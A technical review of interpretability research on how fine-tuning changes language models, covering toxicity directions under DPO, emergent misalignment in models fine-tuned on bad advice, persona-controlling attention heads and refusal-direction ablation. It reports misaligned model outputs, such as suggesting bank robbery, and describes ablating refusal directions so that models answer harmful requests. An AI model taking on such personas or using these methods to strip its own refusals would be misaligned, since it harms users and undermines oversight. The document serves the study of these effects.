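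This does not mean that 70% of the difference between the two versions of GPT-2 lies along the probe's direction. DPO may have moved the residual stream a much shorter distance along it and achieved the rest of its effect in other ways. An experimenter could test this by copying only the DPO model's projection on the direction into the original model and measuring toxicity again, but neither team reports doing so.

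The probe may not be the best single direction, either. Its share, calculated from the scores Lee and colleagues reported, is 85% in GPT-2 and 47% in Llama 2. When they instead subtracted the output vector of one toxic neuron in Llama 2, the share rose to 85%. That neuron was not responsible for 85% of what DPO did. The team used its output vector only as a direction, and subtracted it at the last layer at a strength they chose.

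Subtracting a vector at the last layer also changes the output rather directly, because the model then only has to normalise the residual stream and turn it into a score for each possible next token. The probe's direction lines up with the output vectors of many swear words, so subtracting it works much like a penalty on those words.

DPO may do something similar at the end of the network. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that when DPO compares two possible next tokens after the same prompt, the gap between their log-probabilities is a linear function of the final activation h:

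log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = (u₁ − u₂) · h

The model uses the vectors u₁ and u₂ to score the preferred and the rejected token. Training can widen the gap between the scores by moving h along u₁ − u₂. That direction changes with the pair of tokens, so, as *MetaSteer* notes, the formula alone does not imply one direction for all examples. The direction could be more consistent for toxicity, because many rejected tokens are swear words with similar vectors. It might be less consistent for a preference for accurate or well-organised answers.

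The training data may also favour the probe. Lee and colleagues used the probe to generate the rejected continuations, so DPO on those pairs trains GPT-2 away from text that the probe helped produce. The probe's direction would therefore probably have something to do with the result. Pairs written by people would give a more independent test.

Even toxicity may involve more than one direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues extracted three perpendicular directions from the output vectors of 128 toxic neurons. One corresponded to offensive curse words, one to milder insults and one to sexual terms. Of the neurons they compared with these directions, 74.7% aligned positively with at least one and negatively with another, and 74.3% moved towards toxicity on one and away from it on another. The team concluded that it could not use the three directions to sort neurons into consistent toxic and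 anti-toxic groups, and kept the single probe.

Those percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. Three coin tosses give a mixture of heads and tails 75% of the time, so a neuron with no relation to toxicity would look inconsistent just as often. Most of the neurons in the four groups may therefore be toxic-aligned or anti-toxic only by chance. Their small movements still count towards the total along the probe's direction, but we can learn very little from the labels about what individual neurons do.

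## Misaligned personas: a few heads or one direction

The toxicity studies patched MLP neurons but not attention heads. Research on misaligned personas has focused more on heads. Some experiments restore a few heads in a fine-tuned model, others remove a single direction, and one does both to the same model.

These models show emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes them behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

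The team traced much of this to one direction. They compared learned features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found one they call the toxic persona. Adding its direction at a middle layer made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is the best evidence for the single-direction description, because adding and subtracting the same direction had opposite effects.

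### Organisms trained on bad advice

Most of the later experiments use datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the medical set as 7,049 answers that recommend harmful actions, with a matched set of good answers as a control. They call all three datasets overt because the text is openly harmful. They contrast these with an earlier, covert dataset of 6,000 coding tasks completed with insecure code, where the flaw isn't mentioned in the text.

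To measure misalignment, researchers ask the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 or 70 for coherence.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rates depend on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

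### Three fine-tunes with heads in common

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) used a direction to find heads. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-3B three times with low-rank adapters, once on each kind of bad advice. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then ran the original model with one head's output replaced by that head's output in the fine-tuned model. They scored the head by how much this raised the cosine between the residual stream and the misalignment direction at layer 23, on the last token of the prompt.

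They scored 368 heads in this way. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for every organism. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001

However, the rankings could agree for other reasons. The organisms come from the same original model, and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical organism had written. Some heads might also respond strongly to any fine-tuning on advice. Ranking the heads of an organism trained on good medical advice would test this.

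To see whether the heads affect behavior, the researchers reversed the patch. As each organism wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model reading the same text. They compared this with ten random sets of heads, matched layer by layer. The shares in this table are calculated from their figures:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
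| Rise in cosine, whole organism | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Rise from patching five heads into the original | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Five heads' share of the rise | 22% | 48% | 52% |
| Misaligned answers, organism | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Misaligned answers, five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Misaligned answers, random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misaligned answers removed | 41% | 75% | 73% |

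Each selected set worked better than any of its ten random sets, and the answers did not become less coherent. The five heads produce about half of the movement towards the direction in two organisms and much less in the third, but in all three, restoring them removes a larger share of the misaligned answers than their share of the movement. The selected sublayers in the refusal experiments behaved similarly. Other components also contribute a good deal to the movement, so the five heads are more useful for identifying what to repair than for describing everything that changed.

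The behavioral test used only nine prompts, and the 144 answers in each condition are 16 answers to each prompt. The medical heads beat the random ones by 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. These nine prompts also seem to provoke more misalignment than most, since the organisms gave misaligned answers only 27–35% of the time on a larger set of 168 prompts. Because Haseeb and Tahir trained each organism only once, the same heads might not rank highest after another training run.

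They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism into another. This recovered 59–119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned over aligned answers. The heads therefore do something similar in all three organisms, at least as measured by the probability a model assigns to prewritten answers.

Models can share heads without sharing a direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B, correcting for the tendency of all activations to vary along a few axes. Directions from different datasets had cosines of only 0.03–0.27, whereas directions from insecure-code training runs with different random seeds had cosines of 0.75–0.84. A head can write anywhere in a subspace of many dimensions, so the same head could easily carry different directions in different model organisms.

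### Seventeen heads against one direction

An exploratory experiment from 2026 compared restoring heads with removing the direction, which Haseeb and Tahir did not do. It used Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The experimenter divided the model into 784 heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons and shortlisted 200 of these parts. Each part was scored by how much the fine-tuned model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions improved when that part was copied from the clean model, the one without this fine-tuning. The search then added parts one at a time, rejecting any that lowered the score on an elementary science test too much. It ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP neurons.

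The competing direction was the average activation difference between the two models on medical prompts. A language model judged answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Model or method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
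| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads recovered 24 of the 27 lost safe answers, and removing the direction recovered seven. A search for a learned feature with the same effect found none.

The comparison was uneven because the search picked heads that improved medical answers, while the direction was a plain average. Copying the heads also changed the model's scores on the science questions, by about half as much as on the medical ones, although its accuracy stayed at 100%. Copying 17 random parts barely changed the science scores, so some of the heads' improvement may not be specific to medical advice. The experimenter tested the random parts only on multiple-choice questions, so the written answers lack that control.

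In Llama-3.1-8B, copying 14 parts raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The experimenter got this result only after trying 13 settings for the limit on damage to the science score. The experimenter treats all these figures as worked examples, not measurements, because they come from one random seed, a few dozen questions and a language model judge. Both model organisms were low-rank adapters on frozen weights, and the method may not work on a fully fine-tuned model.

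The parts whose weights had changed most were not the parts that mattered; the rank correlation between weight change and importance was −0.167. This is plausible, since the original weights carried almost all of the shift in Zhu and colleagues' model. But the experimenter describes an adapter that changed only MLP output matrices, which would leave every head's weights unchanged. It is therefore unclear how 17 heads reached the shortlist of the 200 parts with the most-changed weights. Without an explanation, the correlation is weak evidence.

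### What a patch restores and an ablation does not

Directional ablation sets the projection to zero on every input, but the clean model's projection is usually nonzero and varies with the question. A patch copies in the values the clean model computed for that question, and can do so in many dimensions at once. In Qwen2.5-7B, each head's output has 128 dimensions, so patching 17 heads replaces 17 × 128 = 2,176 numbers per token, while ablating a direction at one layer removes one number per token.

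Suppose that two perpendicular directions, r and s, both affect how a model answers. Each pair below gives its projections on r and s:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Fine-tuned model | (6, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Direction r ablated | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Average shift subtracted | (2, 4) | (−1, 0) |
| Clean outputs patched in | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Fine-tuning shifts the activation by (4, 3) on question A and by (4, −3) on question B. The average shift is (4, 0), which lies entirely along r because the shifts along s cancel. Ablating r removes the harmful increase but also erases the clean model's own variation along r. Subtracting the average shift restores the clean model's values along r exactly but leaves the values along s wrong. If fine-tuning had added only a constant offset, as narrow fine-tuning partly does, subtraction would work as well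 as a patch.

Copying more of the clean model should repair more of the behavior. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested an extreme case in *BLOCK-EM*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice with a penalty designed to prevent misalignment, but after longer training about 32% of its answers on their test set were misaligned. For each new token, they then replaced this model's whole residual stream at layer 20 with the clean model's. This eliminated the misalignment, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

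That patch locates the difference at or below layer 20, but it doesn't show which heads or directions carry it. Similarly, the 17 heads may be good places to intervene because many changes pass through them, even if those changes began elsewhere.

A useful intermediate test would patch only the organism's projection on r. In the example, this would give (2, 4) and (−1, 0), the same as subtracting the average. In a real model, the shift along r may vary too, and the patch would then restore it more accurately than subtracting the average. If the patch worked as well as copying the heads, ablation would be weaker because it sets the projection to zero. If the patch worked no better than ablation, the missing part of the behavior would have to lie along other directions. The 17-head experiment did not include this test.

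### Heads that control a persona's style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for heads, arguing that three heads in a single layer control the style of a persona in the same two chat models. However, they compare prompts within each model, not one model with another. They instructed each model to be evil, sycophantic, prone to fabrication, humorous, passionate or helpless, and computed a difference-in-means vector between these instructions and neutral ones.

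The researchers first looked for the layer where the persona's direction changed abruptly and then stayed stable. This was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its persona vector with that of the whole attention sublayer. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six personas. Steering any of them strengthened the personas.

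The score is a head's contribution to one attention sublayer, so it does not measure how much of the residual-stream direction the three heads write. The removal test also involved more than three heads. The persona faded sharply as Izawa and colleagues set high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another. Removing random heads had no such effect. This is good evidence that personas depend on relatively few heads.

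Strong steering tends to make text incoherent. Steering only the selected heads gave the best balance between persona strength and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons with steering at broader sites. In Llama, the exceptions occurred when amplifying the evil, sycophantic and fabricating personas. Steering the residual stream worked better for these, so harmful behavior may require more than a change of style.

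Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that larger models may distribute personas more widely, although these two models also have different architectures.

It is also unclear whether these are the heads that bad-advice training uses. The 17 heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 12 to 19, just below layer 20, which Izawa and colleagues identify. Izawa and colleagues appear to number heads from one, since one of their Llama heads is number 32 in a layer with 32 heads. If they also number layers from one, their layer 20 could be layer 19 in the other experiment, and the two sets of heads could overlap.

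### Removing a direction and adding it

The 17-head experiment also tried to install the misalignment by adding the direction to the clean model at layer 15. On the multiple-choice questions this seemed to work. The average lead of the safe option over the unsafe one fell from 25.1 to −0.2, whereas a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. Written answers to 15 questions changed much less:

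| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The experimenter concludes that removing the direction can partly reverse the misalignment, but adding it cannot cause misalignment. The counts support this less clearly than they seem to, because removing the direction increased safe answers by five and adding it reduced them by five. The evidence for an asymmetry comes from the unsafe answers, which fell by seven after removal and rose by two after addition, and from the random direction, which by itself reduced safe answers by two. With 15 questions, a few different verdicts could change the conclusion.

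Drake and Eberstadt had much larger samples, usually 800 answers per condition. They fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-32B's weights on bad medical advice and ablated the model's own misalignment direction in a band of layers. Misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. Ablating the misalignment direction at every layer reduced the rate to 3% but made the answers less coherent. Ablating a direction taken from an insecure-code model had no effect, so the reduction depended on using the right direction for that model.

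For installation, they added a direction from a model trained on insecure code to a model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, averaged over three training seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small but specific, and it appeared across all eight evaluation questions. The insecure-code models themselves gave misaligned answers only 1.8–3.4% of the time, so a direction taken from them could hardly be expected to produce 21%.

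Adding the medical organism's direction to the base model had a modest effect, clearly distinguishable from the controls only at the highest strength. Removing the same kind of direction from the organism halved its misalignment, so removal worked better than installation in this closer comparison.

Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite pattern with a persona vector they built in the original chat model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. Adding it to that model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%, while adding the insecure-code direction at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. Yet removing the persona vector from the medical organism did not reduce misalignment. A direction that induces the behavior well can therefore play little part in how a particular fine-tuned model produces it.

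*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports more success at installing misalignment, by steering models fine-tuned on good advice along the directions of learned features. In Gemma 3 27B, the best feature raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 25–35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the 17-head experiment, the best feature reached 16%, compared with 21–27% from fine-tuning. These are the best results from dozens of features and several strengths, so they probably overstate what a typical feature can do. The features that installed misalignment most strongly were not reliably the ones that removed it.

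### Why removal might be easier

One explanation is that repair only has to restore something the model can already do. The experimenter who worked with the 17 heads suggests that the adapter overrode the clean model's safe behavior without deleting it. Vetter and colleagues' results fit this idea. They strengthened features that bad-advice training had weakened, and strengthening one such feature cut misalignment in the medical Llama organism from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice weakened features of the same kind. Installing misalignment, by contrast, may require the model to do several unfamiliar things at once.

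The effect of adding or removing one contributor depends on how the contributors combine. If a harmful answer needs both A and B, removing either one prevents it, but adding A alone to a clean model does nothing. If either A or B is enough, adding A to a clean model produces the harmful answer, but removing A from a model that has both changes nothing.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating one persona feature rarely changed the associated behavior, probably because other features carried the same behavior, whereas steering along the feature had a clear effect. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines directions that make models decline to answer questions about things they don't know. In Llama, adding the direction was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it at a single token had little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than adding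 it. Later components in Llama may have compensated for the removal, which would make the direction seem less important than it was.

The strength of the intervention also matters. Ablation can remove only as much of a direction as the model contains, but an experimenter who adds a direction has to choose how much to add. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a moderate strength produced the most misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B and that higher strengths made the text incoherent. Adding the vector at layers 24–25 produced almost no misalignment. Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. A failed installation at one layer and one strength, like the one in the 17-head experiment, is therefore weak evidence that installation is impossible.

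Removing the direction during training can also make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt steered the medical fine-tune away from the misalignment direction as it trained. After they turned the steering off, misaligned answers had risen from 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model. They suggest that training compensated by pushing the model further along the direction. Removing a direction from a finished model works better partly because the weights can no longer adapt.

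These experiments mostly remove misalignment through heads and install it through a direction, so a difference in results could come from either the component or the operation. Copying the organism's heads into the clean model and reading its answers would separate the two. Haseeb and Tahir copied heads from the organism into the clean model but measured only how the residual stream moved. The experimenter with the 17 heads says the result of such a copy could overturn the claimed asymmetry. If the copied heads made the clean model misaligned, the direction would have failed to do so because it carried too little of the difference between the models. If they didn't, the misalignment would have to depend on parts of the organism that neither the heads nor the direction captured.

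## Why testing parts one at a time can mislead

Researchers often look for the heads, neurons or sublayers behind a behavior by changing one part at a time and ranking the parts by their effect. The ranking is reliable if changing several parts together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. But a behavior may depend on the combined contribution of many parts, and then testing them one at a time can miss all of them or attribute to one part an effect that others helped produce.

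### Thresholds

Suppose that ten components each write 1 along a direction in a fine-tuned model and 0 in the original model, and that the behavior appears when the total exceeds 6.5:

| Components removed | Total | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Present |
| Any one | 9 | Present |
| Any two | 8 | Present |
| Any three | 7 | Present |
| Any four | 6 | Absent |

A researcher who tests the ten components separately finds no effect from any of them and might conclude that none matters. Testing all 45 pairs and all 120 triples would also show no effect. So would copying components into the original model one at a time, because each copy raises the total only to 1 and the behavior requires 7.

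Removing four components at once leads to a different mistake. The behavior ends whichever of the 210 possible sets of four is removed, so a researcher who stops at the first success would report a circuit of four components, although the other six do exactly the same thing.

Philosophers call a related problem overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of individual components systematically miss such causes in neural networks, and that researchers may have to search over sets of components. In the example, no single component is enough but any seven are, so testing components one at a time misses them too.

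Measuring the projection as well as the behavior helps, since each removal lowers the total by a visible 10%. It also helps to change all the components together by varying amounts. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) did something similar in *Representational Inertia* with pairs of base and chat models, moving the chat model's residual stream at one layer part of the way towards the base model's. Refusal did not change until they had moved it more than halfway, and most of the drop came after three quarters of the way.

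### Self-repair

A component can also seem unimportant because later components make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) documented this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on other prompts. They then compared how far the score of the model's top answer fell with how much the sublayer had directly added to that score.

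When a sublayer in the middle of the network was removed, later components restored about 70% of its lost contribution. Removing a sublayer that had contributed 1 to the top answer's score would therefore lower that score by only about 0.3. Some of the recovery came from later attention sublayers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

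The amount of compensation depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They removed heads that copy the right name and measured the fall in its lead over the wrong one. They then repeated the removal while holding the heads that compensate at their normal outputs. These are the results for the smallest and largest models they compared, which had the same training data:

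| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the removed heads | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the lead | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall in the lead, compensating heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, removing the heads slightly increased the lead, so an ordinary ablation would have made them look useless. Holding the other heads fixed kept them from compensating and revealed nearly all of the removed heads' contribution. The large model compensated much less. Comparing a component's ablation scores across models therefore requires checking how the rest of each network responds.

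A researcher has to find the compensating heads before holding them fixed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding them can be impossible when components are measured individually in the intact model, because a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component. They instead remove the main components first, test every remaining component again, and rank these by how much their effect has grown.

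They tried this on the same naming task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified three main heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The new ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.67. To compare two models in the same way, a researcher could restore the top-ranked heads to their original outputs and then score the remaining heads again.

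### The size of the intervention

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like self-repair is often a response that was already present, and that its apparent size depends on the strength of the ablation. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right answer.

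They measure an intervention on such a neuron by comparing it with the neuron's normal range. Let a be its activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the paired statement, and m the average of the two. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement. Suppose its activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one:

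| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |

Setting a neuron to zero, a standard ablation, doesn't remove the signal here. On the true statement it moves the neuron's activation far past its value on the false one, and on the false statement it makes the signal four times as strong. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts changes it less, but if the two statements in a pair give nearly equal activations, even a small change is large compared with the difference between them.

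Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contributions of later components changed with the dose. They selected neurons and other directions whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and between doses of −1 and 1 their responses roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Sixteen had a positive slope γ and passed the signal on. The other 52 had a negative slope, so they counteracted it. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 also predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ fairly well.

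A component with b = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 at a dose of 0. A researcher who compared only those two conditions would see the component appear to switch on, although its contribution changes linearly with the dose. A true backup that switches on only below some dose could give the same two readings, so the researcher would need to test at least one more dose to distinguish them.

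The finding may not apply to all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question and chose components by the words they promote. On the naming task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line and counteracted the signal, but the other three may work differently.

The difference between a component's outputs in the two models on the same text is a natural unit for measuring the size of an intervention. Replacing a head's output with the original model's changes it by exactly that amount, but setting it to zero can change it by much more.

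### Redundant layers and features

A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment, on a single Llama model, ablated a separate refusal direction at every layer. Skipping the layer whose direction worked best on its own made no difference. The experimenter interprets this as redundancy across layers, but a simpler explanation is that the ablation acted on the residual stream, so ablating at the next layer removed any signal left at the skipped one. A better test of redundancy would ablate the direction from the outputs of all the other layers' components and leave the skipped layer's output intact.

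*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of redundancy among learned features. The researchers searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose joint removal stops a refusal. Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompts tested, yet removing only the active ones often did not stop the refusal. Once the active features were removed, some of the inactive ones became active. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

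Some of this reactivation is unlikely to be a backup for a particular refusal. In Llama, about 72% of the redundant features became active on the marker that begins every text. A token's activations can depend only on itself and earlier tokens, so the reactivation at that first position can't depend on the request and would be the same for a harmless prompt with the same features removed. In Gemma, the features reactivated on a wider range of tokens, so they are better candidates for true backups.

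### Copying a whole layer's state

Single-layer tests can also give one layer too much credit. The residual stream at layer 8 contains everything the embedding and layers 1 to 8 have written. Sharma and Trivedi point out that replacing this stream at every token is equivalent to running one model's first eight layers and then the other's remaining layers.

Suppose the ten components in the threshold example sit in ten successive layers. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the original after layer 6 gives a total of 6, and copying it after layer 7 gives 7, so the behavior appears at layer 7. Copying in the other direction leaves a total of 7 after layer 3 and 6 after layer 4, so the behavior disappears at layer 4. The two experiments single out different layers, although all ten contribute equally.

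Sharma and Trivedi found a similar mismatch for emergent misalignment. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, copying in the clean model's state reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 19% at layer 8, 4% at layer 10 and at most 3% from layer 12 onwards. Adding noise of the same size left the rate at 23–39%. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the clean model caused misalignment only when the state came from most of the way through the network. Layers above 12 may therefore contribute to the misalignment but be unable to produce it alone. For the same reason, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's successful patch at layer 20 does not rule out relevant changes in later layers.

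An experimenter can isolate a layer by replacing only its weights and letting it process whatever state reaches it. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced one, two or four consecutive layers of a Llama 2 chat model with the base model's, refusal hardly changed. Replacing some groups of eight layers reduced it substantially, but in two other models even groups of eight did not eliminate it. Yet copying the whole state at a single layer had reduced refusal in all three models. Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to individual heads and neurons by transplanting their weights, which separates changes in a component itself from changes it only passes on.

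The choice of token positions to copy also affects which layer seems important. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that has been told not to use a certain word. Copying in the state at one token position from a run without the instruction had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed, copying in the state at layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38. Copying in only the attention output never changed it by more than 0.10. The late effect shows where the information had accumulated but doesn't identify the layer that produced it.

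Leaving out a single token can also matter. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied stored vectors from fine-tuned models into the original models. Later tokens use these vectors to attend to earlier ones. Including the last token of the prompt made a large difference for misalignment and sycophancy.

### Is alignment localised in one layer?

*Alignment is Localized* uses whole-state patching to argue that preference training acts through a few middle layers. It compares Llama-3.2-1B with its chat version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Copying the chat model's state into the base model had the largest effect around the middle of the 16 layers and little effect in early or late ones.

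A peak at layer 8 would not show that layer 8 produces the effect, since the copied state includes everything from the layers below. The small effect in late layers is puzzling because, if the copy covers every token, patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the chat model. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix would still come from the base model. Either the copy covered only some tokens, or the middle-layer hybrids favored the preferred responses more strongly than the chat model does. The second explanation is plausible, since Laubrock's hybrids sometimes moved further from the base model's score than the fine-tuned model had.

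The paper's second argument uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 has a nonzero coefficient. But distances at neighboring layers are likely to be strongly correlated because the residual stream is a running sum, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. The coefficient is also negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at layer 8 predicts a smaller effect.

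In a third result, four directions reproduce almost the entire effect of patching layer 9. The main text says they account for about 15% of the variance, but a table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The discrepancy matters because copied activations with only 15% of the variance would have lost much of the information about the text being processed. If they still produced almost the full effect, that effect might have little to do with the content of the responses.

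The results fit either a change that begins in a few middle layers or one that builds up gradually. Swapping the weights of layer 8 alone, and then of wider groups of layers, would help distinguish the two. By its own account, the paper covers one model family and a small part of one dataset.

### Tests that can detect a spread-out difference

Removing several components together reveals effects that single tests miss, but joint removal alone can't tell a concentrated difference from a spread-out one. Compare the ten equal components with a second model in which four components write 2 each and six write ⅓ each. The total is again 10 and the threshold 6.5. In the first model the selected four are an arbitrary choice, and in the second they are the four largest:

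| Components removed | Ten equal components | Four large, six small |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9, present | At least 8, present |
| The selected four | 6, absent | 2, absent |
| The other six | 4, absent | 8, present |
| Four of the other six, at random | 6, absent | 8.7, present |

The first two tests give the same results for both models. Removing the complement (everything outside the selected set) gives different results for each, as does testing random sets. Siu and colleagues tested the complement for refusal, and the persona experiments used random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

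Random sets should come from the same layers as the selected set because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network than a change in a late one. Gong and colleagues matched theirs more strictly, keeping the 16 of 5,000 random sets of three heads that were most similar to the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets first did not help them find the backups (the score fell to 0.40), so the earlier success depended on which heads they had removed. The number of random sets also matters, because with ten, a selected set no better than the others would still come first one time in 11.

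Varying the size of the intervention guards against the opposite error, which is judging a component indispensable when it isn't. If an experimenter sets any one of the ten equal components to −3, the total falls to 6 and the behavior disappears, so each component would look indispensable. Setting that component to 0, its value in the original model, leaves the total at 9 and the behavior intact.

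## Subspaces, learned features and pieces of weight as units

The experiments so far described the difference between two models in terms of parts of the architecture (heads, neurons and sublayers) or a single direction. A behavior learned in training does not have to correspond to any of these, so researchers have also tried subspaces of several directions, features learned from activations, and pieces of weight matrices.

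### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means returns one vector, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by gradient descent. They froze a chat model and trained only a vector, so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests, adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless requests would leave the answers unchanged. The resulting directions removed refusals about as well as difference-in-means and lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average.

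To look for several directions at once, they trained N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N so that every combination with non-negative weights would meet the same conditions:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

Such combinations form a cone, with the vectors b as its edges. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions failed, especially in small models.

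A cone could appear even if only one direction mattered. Suppose the whole refusal signal lies along the middle of a five-dimensional cone. The middle has a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with each edge and a higher cosine with everything in between. Adding 10 units along any direction in the cone therefore adds at least 4.5 along the middle, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Ablating an edge would remove only 20% of the signal, but ablating a randomly sampled direction would remove 71% on average, because most samples lie well inside the cone. Tan's rough figures for Gemma 2B suggest that changing an answer requires removing about that share. Ablation would then work for most samples and fail for those near the edges, much as the team observed.

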